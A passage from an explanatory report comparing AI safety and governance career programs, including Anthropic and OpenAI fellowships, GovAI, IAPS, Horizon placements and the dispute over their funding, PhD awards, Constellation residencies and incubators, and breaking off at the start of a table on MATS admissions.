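The reinforcement learning track differs most clearly from the pilot. Fellows on this track may build environments that make Claude better at tasks in their own field. An environment is a simulated task that scores a model's attempts so that training can reward the better ones. This is capabilities work, and Anthropic's posting refers to "capabilities-focused projects". Other projects on the track build environments for safety-related tasks.

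Anthropic also changed the motivation it looks for in applicants. In the safety posting from the start of 2026, it sought people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In the reinforcement learning posting, it seeks people motivated by making AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole", a broader description that would fit most applicants for any job at the company.

The systems track is harder to classify. Fellows might write a program that imitates specialised AI chips, extend an open-source project to run on more kinds of chip, or build computing infrastructure for other fellows. Faster software helps whoever uses it, and infrastructure for other fellows helps safety about as much as their projects do. Anthropic gives the same past project as an example for both security and systems fellows. In it, AI agents found flaws worth $4.6 million in blockchain smart contracts,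 programs that hold and transfer money automatically. Security researchers can learn from such work how much damage an AI attacker could do, and the engineers who built the agents learned how to run them at scale.

Anthropic has begun to separate fellows who work on safety and security from those who work on capabilities. Constellation, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs the Astra Fellowship, handles applications and supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the capabilities fellows itself. At first everyone applied through the same portal, which Anthropic said it was working to change. For January 2027, the ML systems and reinforcement learning tracks have their own application and a workspace in San Francisco, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a copy of the job posting on the recruitment site WFH.team.

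"Safety fellowship" is therefore still an accurate name for one track, and arguably for the security track, but no longer for the whole program. A track's name isn't enough to tell whether a project is safety work, so applicants who care about the difference should ask which projects their likely mentors are offering. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of its 200 fellows were on each track, or whether the 25–50% who received offers include people hired to do capabilities work.

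Anthropic's newest fellowships are further from safety research. STEM Fellows, who are scientists and engineers, and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, who come from fields such as philosophy, economics and law, will spend four months from January 2027 helping Claude reason about hard problems in their subjects. Most have a doctorate or are finishing one. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that more than 20 people took part in a pilot for scientists earlier in 2026, and that their datasets and tests now feed into Claude's training. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* lists AI safety among the subjects that need this kind of reasoning, but mostly describes work on testing and improving Claude. These fellows get access to Anthropic's internal evaluation tools, which the safety fellows generally do not have.

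### OpenAI's two models

OpenAI's first safety fellowship resembles Anthropic's early cohorts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, the fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and is open to researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. Fellows can work at Constellation or remotely. OpenAI provides mentors from its staff, a monthly stipend, computing support and credits for its public API, but no access to its internal systems.

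The research areas for OpenAI's fellowship include robustness, privacy, ethics, the supervision of AI agents and the worst kinds of misuse, and applicants can come from social science as well as computer science. Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems). Applications closed on 3 May and OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by 25 July, so some people had to keep their autumn free for almost three months without knowing whether they had a place. The first cohort has not finished, so there are no results to compare with Anthropic's.

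OpenAI started its Residency in April 2022 for researchers and engineers who did not yet work in AI. It replaced two older programs, Scholars and Fellows, and had less formal teaching than those programs. Residents spent six months as salaried employees working on the company's active projects. There was one track for software engineers and another for scientists from fields such as physics and neuroscience. According to OpenAI, residents later earned $17,500 a month and joined research teams to help build "cutting edge AI systems". Unlike the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Residency offered help with immigration.

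The Residency was a way into AI research in general, and a resident might never work on safety. OpenAI also openly used it to recruit. The company said that its earlier mentorship programs had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, about one in six of its technical staff.

### Senior people and students

The Anthropic Residency opened in autumn 2026 for people much further into their careers. It is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and senior engineers who want to move into work on making AI safe and beneficial. They need no background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and residents get a mentor, time for private study and access to Anthropic's frontier models.

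The argument for the Residency is that, as AI models become more capable, researchers increasingly need to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing. Senior people from other fields often have these skills already and can learn the machine learning they lack. Lovkush Agarwal's case for replacing ARENA's exercises with research projects rested on a similar view. Anthropic points out that many of its own senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists. But this shows only that some people manage the move, since it leaves out those who tried and failed. Someone with excellent judgment about physics may still choose poor questions in a new field.

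The Residency also has a mixed scope. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), an automated summary of the London posting, describes it as a way into safety research but lists machine learning systems and reinforcement learning among the teams residents might join.

The table converts each program's pay to US dollars a week, using 52 weeks to the year. OpenAI's Residency appears on its later terms.

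| Program | Length | Weekly pay | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 | Open models and public APIs |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Public API only, no internal systems |
| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | About $4,000 | Work inside research teams |
| Anthropic STEM and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | 4 months | About $5,800–9,600 | Claude, plus internal evaluation tools for Conceptual Reasoning Fellows |
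| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | About $6,700–9,600 | Frontier models |

Pay rises with seniority and with how closely people work with the company's own systems. The lowest-paid safety fellows mostly use publicly available tools, while people who help improve Claude are paid more and have more access to it.

Some Google DeepMind researchers mentor newcomers through SPAR and Pivotal. Students can also join Google DeepMind teams through Google's Student Researcher Program, which covers all kinds of research, so those who want a safety project have to find a team that does safety work.

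### A long hiring trial

Like the pilot before it, the four-month fellowship also serves as a long hiring trial, after which either side can decline to continue. Anthropic's pilot fellows were not officially its employees, so it did not have to dismiss anyone it decided not to keep. In the early terms, Anthropic already asked for people interested in a full-time job there, and in an older residency, it preferred candidates who were open to staying. Anthropic also gets research, such as the method against jailbreaks, even from fellows it never hires.

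Fellows get a similar chance to judge the company, along with a mentor, good pay and a public piece of work to show other employers. Anthropic says it has helped many fellows who did not join the company find safety work elsewhere, but it gives no number. People disagree about whether it is good for safety that so many fellows go to the companies.

Fellows depend on one company for their pay, their range of projects and possibly a later job, and a mentor's opinion strongly influences the hiring decision. A fellow may therefore hesitate to pursue a finding that would embarrass the company, even if nobody discourages it. The study of blackmail is some evidence that Anthropic publishes unwelcome results, but those results also reflected badly on its competitors. A fellow's paper criticising Anthropic's own safety practices would be a better test. At MATS, a mentor also influences a fellow's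 future, but a different organisation pays the stipend, and the other fellows work for mentors from many employers.

Programs that depend on companies can also change quickly. Anthropic widened its fellowship from safety and security to five tracks within a few months in 2026, without needing an outside funder's approval. Constellation now provides workspace for fellows from Anthropic, OpenAI and its own Astra program. If Anthropic or OpenAI moved its fellows elsewhere, as Anthropic has done with the reinforcement learning track, the people left in Berkeley would have fewer colleagues to learn from.

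## Policy fellowships and European summer research programs

Policy programs prepare people for work in AI governance through research fellowships or placements. In a research fellowship, a fellow spends about three months writing about a policy question under a supervisor. In a placement, the program trains a fellow and then pays for a job in a legislature, government agency or think tank. Research fellows usually work with someone who already cares about AI safety, while placed fellows take instructions from people who may not.

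### Research fellowships

GovAI hosted 81 people on its three-month seasonal fellowships in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI's director put the number of full-time fellows at 74, so some of the others may have been part-time. GovAI received about 18,000 applications, roughly 220 per place, though some people may have applied to more than one of the year's three rounds. Even so, it seems even harder to get into than the Anthropic fellowship.

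GovAI's next London fellowship round runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027 and pays £12,000. Fellows on the research track spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal with their supervisor. They might write a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. Applicants start with a written application, and strong applicants then take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. The later stages are a paid work test (a timed task close to the real work), an interview and reference checks. GovAI requires no particular degree but expects the strongest candidates to have relevant graduate study, research or professional experience.

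GovAI opened a Washington fellowship in October 2025. Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers $21,000 for the same 12 weeks and emphasises bipartisan cooperation. Applicants need the right to work in the United States, but GovAI can sponsor visas for London.

About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, in temporary posts or working in another field, sometimes technical AI safety. Fellows from 2025 have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, think tanks, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

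The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives fellows less freedom to choose their topic. Fellows usually join work their supervisor is already doing, and IAPS accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort. The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* has up to 45 places. Fellows can work in Washington, in London or remotely, but everyone spends the first two weeks in Washington. Applicants complete a written task and a short recorded interview, then a live interview, and mentors make the final decision on whom they work with.

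IAPS attracts some very senior people. Yvette Bourcicot was a principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army before she joined, and as a fellow she helped another organisation support the implementation of state AI safety laws. Dave Banerjee, who wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering and hidden loyalties, is now a researcher at IAPS and a MATS mentor. More than half of the last cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks.

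Both organisations now also take fellows who do not want to do research. GovAI introduced an applied track in summer 2026 because the field was short of operations and communications staff and people who can deal with policymakers. On GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, fellows work on projects that GovAI or its partners propose. Past fellows have organised a series of events, written memos on current policy questions and designed a course for policymakers. Employers can judge an event organiser more easily by this kind of work than by a paper.

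### Placements in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places fellows who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a repost of Horizon's call for applicants, describes the 2027 round. Applicants answer written questions, take a short paid work test, and go through interviews and reference checks. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November 2026.

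From January to March, fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. The training is part-time and online, so they can keep their jobs, and it ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they apply to host organisations. Horizon helps with introductions and interview preparation but does not assign anyone to an office. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a host. They usually start in the summer, almost a year after they applied.

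Past hosts include the State Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fellows with less than three years of experience and no doctorate can go only to think tanks.

TechCongress follows the same model but places people only in Congress. Its 16th cohort, in 2026, had 15 technologists, who joined House and Senate offices and committees after an orientation. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists climate resilience and defence technology among their backgrounds, and they advise on energy, privacy and cybersecurity as well as AI. A fellow might therefore work on AI safety, but the program covers technology policy more broadly.

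Talos, a Brussels-based program, prepares people for careers in European AI policy. It combines part-time online training with time in the city, and some fellows go on to paid placements, often at think tanks. A think tank placement can resemble a research fellowship, except that the host organisation chooses the work.

The table compares current terms. Horizon appears to quote annual salaries, so a junior fellow who stays for six months would earn about half the figure shown.

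| Program | Length | Pay | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI research track, London | 12 weeks | £12,000 | Fellow, with a supervisor |
| GovAI, Washington | 12 weeks | $21,000 | Fellow, with a supervisor |
| IAPS | 12 weeks | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Usually the supervisor |
| Horizon, junior fellow | 6 months | $78,000 salary | Host think tank |
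| Horizon, fellow | 12 months, sometimes renewed | $130,000 salary | Host office or think tank |
| Horizon, senior fellow | 12 months, sometimes renewed | At least $190,000 salary | Host office or think tank |

All Horizon fellows also receive $17,000 in place of benefits.

### How policy programs measure success

Technical fellowships can measure their output by counting papers, and GovAI can do so to some extent. The work of a fellow in a Senate office is harder to measure, because the fellow may spend a year writing memos that nobody outside the office reads. If a bill passes, dozens of people have worked on it, and the senator rightly gets the credit or the blame.

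Placed fellows also have to serve their hosts. If a senator opposes a rule that a fellow favours, the fellow's job is to help the senator argue against it. A program that counted the laws its fellows influenced would be claiming credit for elected officials' decisions, and would give people reason to suspect that it was directing its fellows.

Placement programs tend to measure their success by the jobs their alumni take. Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier assessment by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, put the share who had stayed in such work at 100%. These figures suggest that hosts find the fellows useful and that fellows like the work. They don't show whether any policy improved, or how many fellows would have found a government job without the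 fellowship.

Horizon's 90% placement rate does not show that it does better than GovAI, whose rate is 60%. GovAI counts only longer-term jobs in AI governance, a year after the fellowship. Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government, including in biotechnology, and doesn't say when it made the count. Horizon's fellows also spend months working in the kind of organisation that might hire them.

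### The dispute over funded fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Horizon began as Open Philanthropy's own technology policy fellowship, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 in January 2022. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

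US law allows nonprofits to pay fellows who work in government, so the objections were about ethics. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from existing harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would protect the few companies able to comply with it.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

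Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that it had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows, and that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic investment to his philanthropic work. Several congressional offices said that elected members set policy and senior staff supervised the fellows.

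The financial charge looks weaker than the one about priorities. A co-founder of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing that June, which conflicts with the idea that fellows were promoting a rule Anthropic wanted. Horizon's reply on priorities is incomplete, because a funder does not need to give fellows orders if the program mostly attracts people who already share its concerns. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. However, host offices choose their own fellows, and the Politico article did not identify a provision that a fellow had inserted against a member's wishes.

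The criticism returned in 2025, when the argument had moved from licensing to export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Horizon's published profiles of its fellows give donors evidence of its value, but they also give critics evidence of its influence. They mentioned two fellows who had worked on export controls.

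Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, a mix that did not obviously favour either party's priorities. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic claims about AI.

Horizon's known funding has changed too, but outsiders still cannot fully trace it. The foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a table compiled from tax filings, shows that the largest gifts in 2024 came from National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both pass on money for other donors, whom the table doesn't name. Horizon may depend less than before on its first funder, now called Coefficient Giving, but these filings do not provide the disclosure Skaggs asked for.

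Congress still needs the expertise. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes staff whose bosses tell them to do something on AI without further direction. Companies often fill the gap with briefings. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it concerned AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff already in Congress or the administration. This avoids the question of who pays a fellow's salary, but busy staff have little time to learn a subject that an outside expert would already know. Zwetsloot hoped that government would one day have enough permanent experts to make programs like his unnecessary.

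### European summer programs

Another group of fellowships grew out of research on existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had already stopped its summer fellowship when the University of Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. The university's philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, which would have made it difficult to start any new program. GovAI, which had been part of FHI, left Oxford in 2021 and continued its fellowships.

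ERA, in Cambridge, is the clearest example of a European summer program that has survived. It was started by a local existential risk group and now focuses on AI. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists 30 people, with nine working on technical safety, nine on technical governance and 12 on AI governance more broadly. Technical governance covers the engineering needed to make rules work, such as tests and monitoring.

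ERA accepts people at very different career stages. One fellow was about to start the second year of an undergraduate degree, and another had spent 13 years at Meta, most recently as head of data analytics. Christina Krawec, who had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, studied which of its methods for checking nuclear programs might apply to AI. Eugene Kim, a lawyer and engineer, built a test of whether AI models comply with American housing discrimination law. Chris Leong, who criticized AI Safety Camp's project selection, continued research on AI advisers that he had begun at the camp.

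ERA now also runs in winter. Its next cohort meets from 18 January to 26 March 2027, and applications closed on 13 September, according to Larkin. ERA covers visas and research expenses, so it is open to people who are ineligible for GovAI's Washington program and IAPS's Washington track.

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran summer research programs in the early 2020s that paired students and recent graduates with mentors on subjects including AI, biosecurity and nuclear war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, has run a summer fellowship on the much narrower question of how to prevent futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. Few employers work on that question, so its fellows have fewer places to continue their work than ERA fellows in AI governance do.

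ERA fellows can go on to larger policy programs. Patrick Fitz studied China's efforts to build its own advanced chipmaking machines at ERA in summer 2025, and Brandon Sayler worked on forecasting AI capabilities. Both then joined GovAI's London fellowship for January to April 2026, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

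## PhD funding, residencies and incubators

People who need more than a few months can look for a funded PhD or a place in a shared research office, and those who want to start an organisation can apply to an incubator.

### Funding for a doctorate

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used to pay for doctorates in machine learning. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists eight students in the 2019 class, ten in 2020, four in 2021 and 11 in 2022. The 2022 class seems to have been the last. More than 380 people applied for the ten places in 2020. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in AI's long-term effects, and let fellows decide which research was most valuable.

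Each Open Phil AI Fellow received $40,000 a year to live on and $10,000 a year for research, plus tuition and fees up to the fifth year of the doctorate, according to Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy set aside about $7.5 million for the four classes, or roughly $226,000 per student.

The other main funder was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong regulation of advanced AI. It paid half the cost of funding five of Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 winners of its own award, eight from 2022 and only two from 2025. The award, named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, covers five years of tuition and fees, a $40,000 annual stipend in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses.

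Applicants had to plan research on preventing a catastrophe that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Work on keeping self-driving cars from crashing did not qualify on its own, and neither did work on making AI systems more competent.

The award also comes with a condition about later jobs. The Future of Life Institute considers it harmful for its fellows to join a company that is racing to build AGI and not pushing for binding regulation, even on a safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who joins such a company within two years of finishing must give half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both sides accept. A student who began in 2025 and took five years could not join one of these companies without this obligation until about 2032. Anthropic's fellowship, by contrast, encourages fellows to take such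 jobs. The condition may also deter applicants who are undecided about where to work.

The Future of Life Institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the program, and has given no date for reopening. The institute also funded postdoctoral researchers, who needed a written promise of support from a mentor, usually a professor, according to Harvard's *Future of Life Institute*.

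Prospective students in Britain can still apply to doctoral centres, which train students in groups. UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, gave £117 million to 12 such centres in AI, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*. The York centre, SAINTS, specialises in safety and will open its 2027–28 competition in November or December 2026. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* offers a tax-free stipend of £20,780 a year and covers fees. The degree takes four years full-time or eight part-time.

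York asks for a first-class degree, or an upper second with a master's, but will consider relevant work experience instead. Applicants can come from law, philosophy or health sciences as well as computing, and those whose programming is weak take a short course before they start. They don't need a supervisor or research proposal to apply. Academics read the first-stage applications without seeing names, then invite the best applicants to York for group discussions and an interview. Some places have further limits, such as a 2025 law studentship that was only for people who qualified for home fees, according to the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

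York uses "safe" more broadly than the Future of Life Institute does. It works with more than 30 partners, including companies and regulators, and much of its research concerns autonomous systems of the kind the institute excludes. King's College London and Imperial College London run a second centre, which focuses on symbolic AI, systems that reason with explicit rules. Applicants concerned mainly with catastrophic risk would need to check that a supervisor at either centre shares that interest.

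### Four years of depth

A doctoral student has time to try another idea when one fails. One MATS team in winter 2026 had about seven weeks for its main project after choosing it. Doctorates may also help produce the mentors that the fellowships need. Caspar Oesterheld and Yawen Duan, both Buterin fellows from 2023, are among the mentors in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows, has a stream at MATS. The funders picked people who were already promising, so these three may have become mentors without the money.

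One drawback of a PhD is its length. A student who starts at York in September 2027 will finish in 2031, and many people in the field expect AI to change enormously before then. A student halfway through a thesis cannot change subject as easily as BlueDot rebuilt its courses after one model announcement. PhD stipends are also low. In 13 weeks, a LASR Labs fellow earns nearly three quarters of a York student's annual stipend.

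How much the length of a doctorate matters depends partly on what students do during it. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI within three years might choose a fellowship, because a thesis would come too late. But doctoral students publish before they finish. Three Buterin fellows, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of RLHF, a year after winning their awards. Students like them can do safety research at a university, though they might have more computing power or closer contact with the newest models elsewhere. A student who expects slower progress has more reason to value the training.

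The two philanthropic programs were always small. Open Philanthropy's four classes and the Buterin list together include 43 people, counting the five people on both lists only once, compared with 446 for MATS. Both programs are closed to new applicants in 2026, so a student who wants a doctorate must rely mostly on university funding or a doctoral centre.

### Residencies and shared offices

Constellation runs a seven-floor research centre in Berkeley for more than 25 organisations and also houses OpenAI's safety fellows. It argues that researchers who work near each other learn a good deal that nobody writes down, and compares Berkeley to Silicon Valley, where engineers, investors and companies became more useful to one another as their number grew.

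Researchers who share an office can learn things that courses don't cover, such as that another group tried the same activation patching experiment last month and got nothing. The MATS fellow's dinner conversation, which helped them avoid two dead ends, is a small piece of evidence that such exchanges save time. Directors can also get to know people they might hire. Nobody seems to have measured these benefits, and Constellation has an interest in promoting them. Spending so much time together may also lead researchers to adopt the same assumptions.

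Newcomers can get access to Constellation's building through the Astra Fellowship. The first round offered grants of $15,000 for ten weeks of research, with decisions due by December 2023. The fellowship now lasts five months and has streams in empirical research and in strategy and governance. Empirical fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants to the empirical stream go through an application screening, a coding test with reference checks, work tests and an interview, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. They need at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include someone from its own network. Constellation can trust a referee it knows, but the advice favours people who already have contacts in the field.

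Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. It doesn't give the size of the cohort or say how many would have found such work anyway, and it chose applicants who wanted these jobs. One fellow, Aryan Bhatt, was mentored by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, then joined Redwood, where he now runs a team. He also mentors Astra fellows. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo at Astra on the scenario that became *AI 2027*, then co-founded the AI Futures Project.

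Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is for people who already work full-time on AI safety. Visitors continue their own research for three to six months, and Constellation covers housing, travel and weekday meals but pays no stipend. It expects them in the office about three days a week and sets no compulsory activities. A researcher from a government or university can visit without leaving their job, while someone without a salary may need to ask for financial help. Since summer 2026, Constellation has also offered the three-month Generator Residency to generalists who build projects for the field rather than do research.

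LISA, the London office where ARENA runs its bootcamp, serves a similar purpose. Astra uses it as a second hub for fellows based in Britain, and bootcamp participants can meet staff from the organisations that work there.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of the University of California, Berkeley, and seems to lead more naturally to a doctorate. Three of the 11 fellows whose doctorates Open Philanthropy funded in 2022 had already worked with CHAI. Cynthia Chen and Lauro Langosco had been interns there, and Erik Jenner had worked with the centre on reward learning, which tries to infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback.

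### How an incubator works

Some incubators recruit founders first and help them choose a problem, while others start with a problem nobody is working on and look for someone to take it up. Atlas Computing takes the second approach, according to the list *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, drafting milestones and finding early funders before it recruits a leader. Coefficient Giving does some of both. One of its grantmakers wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that persuading a suitable person to start a missing project had worked well but took far more staff time than assessing applications.

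Project Tailwind is Coefficient Giving's attempt to do this on a larger scale. It uses talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals and pitch days, according to *About Project Tailwind*. Founders who need to test an idea can ask for $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months. The next stage offers up to $20 million, and the largest grants could exceed $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The FAQ advises people to talk first to anyone already working on their problem, because a new team inside an existing organisation may be better than a new organisation.

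Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program* concentrates on matching co-founders, because researchers often lack business experience and entrepreneurs often lack technical knowledge. Participants work with possible co-founders before committing to one. The program also offers mentors, a stipend on request and access to a circle of donors. Donors must be able to give at least $15,000 a year to join the circle, but they don't promise to fund anyone.

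Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco, invests in existing teams and helps their founders choose problems, find their first customers and raise money. Surplus, run by Manifund and Lightcone, makes a similar offer to software startups. It invests $100,000 through a SAFE, an agreement that gives the investor shares when the company next raises money. Because the SAFE caps the company's value at $2 million, the $100,000 buys about 5% of the company, before later investment dilutes the stake. Manifund and Lightcone's *Surplus* points out that even a failed project shows possible employers what its founder can do.

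Constellation's incubator used to accept people who did not yet have an idea. Its replacement, the Founders Residency, is for founders who have already tested their plan with people who know the area. Teams get desks, a staff adviser, and a review around the fourth month, and most move out at the end.

| Program | Length | Who it is for | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact pilot | Winter 2024–25 | Founders, including those seeking a co-founder | Stipend on request |
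| Seldon Labs, second batch | January–April 2026 | 5–10 teams in AI security and assurance | Investment at the start |
| Surplus | 12 weeks from July 2026 | Software founders | $100,000 for future shares |
| Constellation Founders Residency | January–July 2027 | 3–6 teams with a tested plan | None, and no equity taken |
| MATS founding track | January–April 2027 | Founders and people who build programs | $6,400 a month |

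The MATS track works like a fellowship, with participants joining a mentor such as Dewi Erwan of BlueDot, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone or the investors at Juniper Ventures. The track has not had a full round yet, so there is no record of what its fellows launch.

### How many organisations survive

There are no good public figures on how many incubated organisations survive. Catalyze Impact introduced 11 organisations from its London pilot and reported that several had received initial funding. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of its organisations, which would be four of the 11, to each raise more than $1 million within a year. It also aimed for three in five participants to still be working with a co-founder from the program four months after it ended. When Catalyze introduced the 11 organisations, it was too early to tell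 whether it had met either target.

Seldon Labs reported that companies from its first batch, including Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, had raised more than $10 million. Asked how much of this depended on Seldon, co-founder Esben Kran claimed credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6% of the total. He also said that Seldon had made Workshop Labs's funding round possible and had blocked an investor who might have ruined a company's mission. He admitted that Seldon had changed the companies' strategies less, because the founders had strong opinions. Some of these companies would probably have raised money without Seldon.

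### The case for founders

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives more status to researchers and prolific writers than to people who build organisations. He says that would-be founders therefore go elsewhere, which leaves too few places for new researchers to work, since one founder may create jobs for dozens of people. Kidd acknowledges that he lacks evidence for many of his claims and, as a founder himself, has a conflict of interest.

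He responds to the worry that rapid growth would lower the quality of research by noting that most able people don't work on AI safety yet. Even if average quality fell, he expects the total benefit to rise. If the field doubled and the average value of a researcher's work fell by a quarter, the total value would still grow by half. But this calculation assumes that newcomers do no harm and take little of the best researchers' time. The second assumption is doubtful because mentors' time is limited.

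Another objection is that good founders succeed without help. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd cites the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which has supported some great companies. Its record shows that able founders join accelerators, but not how well they would have done without one.

One commenter argued that the most prominent founders in AI safety founded Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, so encouraging founders could speed up the race that safety researchers fear. The commenter also thought the best safety organisations came from people who wrote a lot and understood the problems well. Kidd preferred to judge by groups such as Redwood, METR, GovAI and BlueDot, and thought a new safety organisation would rarely do much harm unless it became a frontier lab or a damaging advocacy group. His examples all succeeded, so they are weak evidence about the average new organisation.

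Another commenter wanted founders to be more cautious than ordinary entrepreneurs, because a failed safety organisation can damage other people's work or the field's reputation, not just lose its investors' money. Someone else agreed that the field undervalues building things but thought the benefit came from starting work that nobody else does, so a second copy of METR would add little.

### Companies that sell safety

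Catalyze accepts both nonprofits and companies, while Seldon and Surplus favour companies. The organisers of Surplus argue that paying customers give quick evidence that a product is useful, and that companies can raise more money and reward staff with shares. Charities can also buy services from these companies or invest in them. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares the opportunity to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helps the internet economy grow by making it trustworthy.

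The comparison is strongest for harms that customers suffer themselves. A bank buys protection from hackers because it would lose money in a breach, but a catastrophe caused by an AI system would mostly hurt people who never bought anything. Coefficient Giving warns founders that revenue may not reflect the impact they care about, and Seldon lists drifting away from safety-critical problems as one of its likely failures. Seldon's first companies signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic, and a small company that depends on such a customer may hesitate to publish bad news about the customer's models.

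One partial remedy is the public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a stated public good as well as profit. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to fund for-profit projects in any other form, and Seldon helped its companies adopt it. The form protects directors who put the mission first but does little to make them do so. Although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the Future of Life Institute still asks fellows who go there to give away half their pay.

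## How applicants are selected

Few fellowships have published evidence on whether they choose applicants well. MATS has the most complete record. An unsigned analysis of its admissions, dated 10 May 2026, appears to be its own work (MATS, 2026). The analysis covers the sixth to tenth rounds and uses application data, mentors' ratings, publications and an opt-in alumni survey. Its written summaries sometimes contradict its tables, which are more reliable.

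### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS's central review in summer 2026, its tenth round, began with a form on which applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model rejected those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, then scored the others against written rubrics. MATS sent the highest scorers on to stream review, where they applied to particular streams and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. The counts come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

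| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
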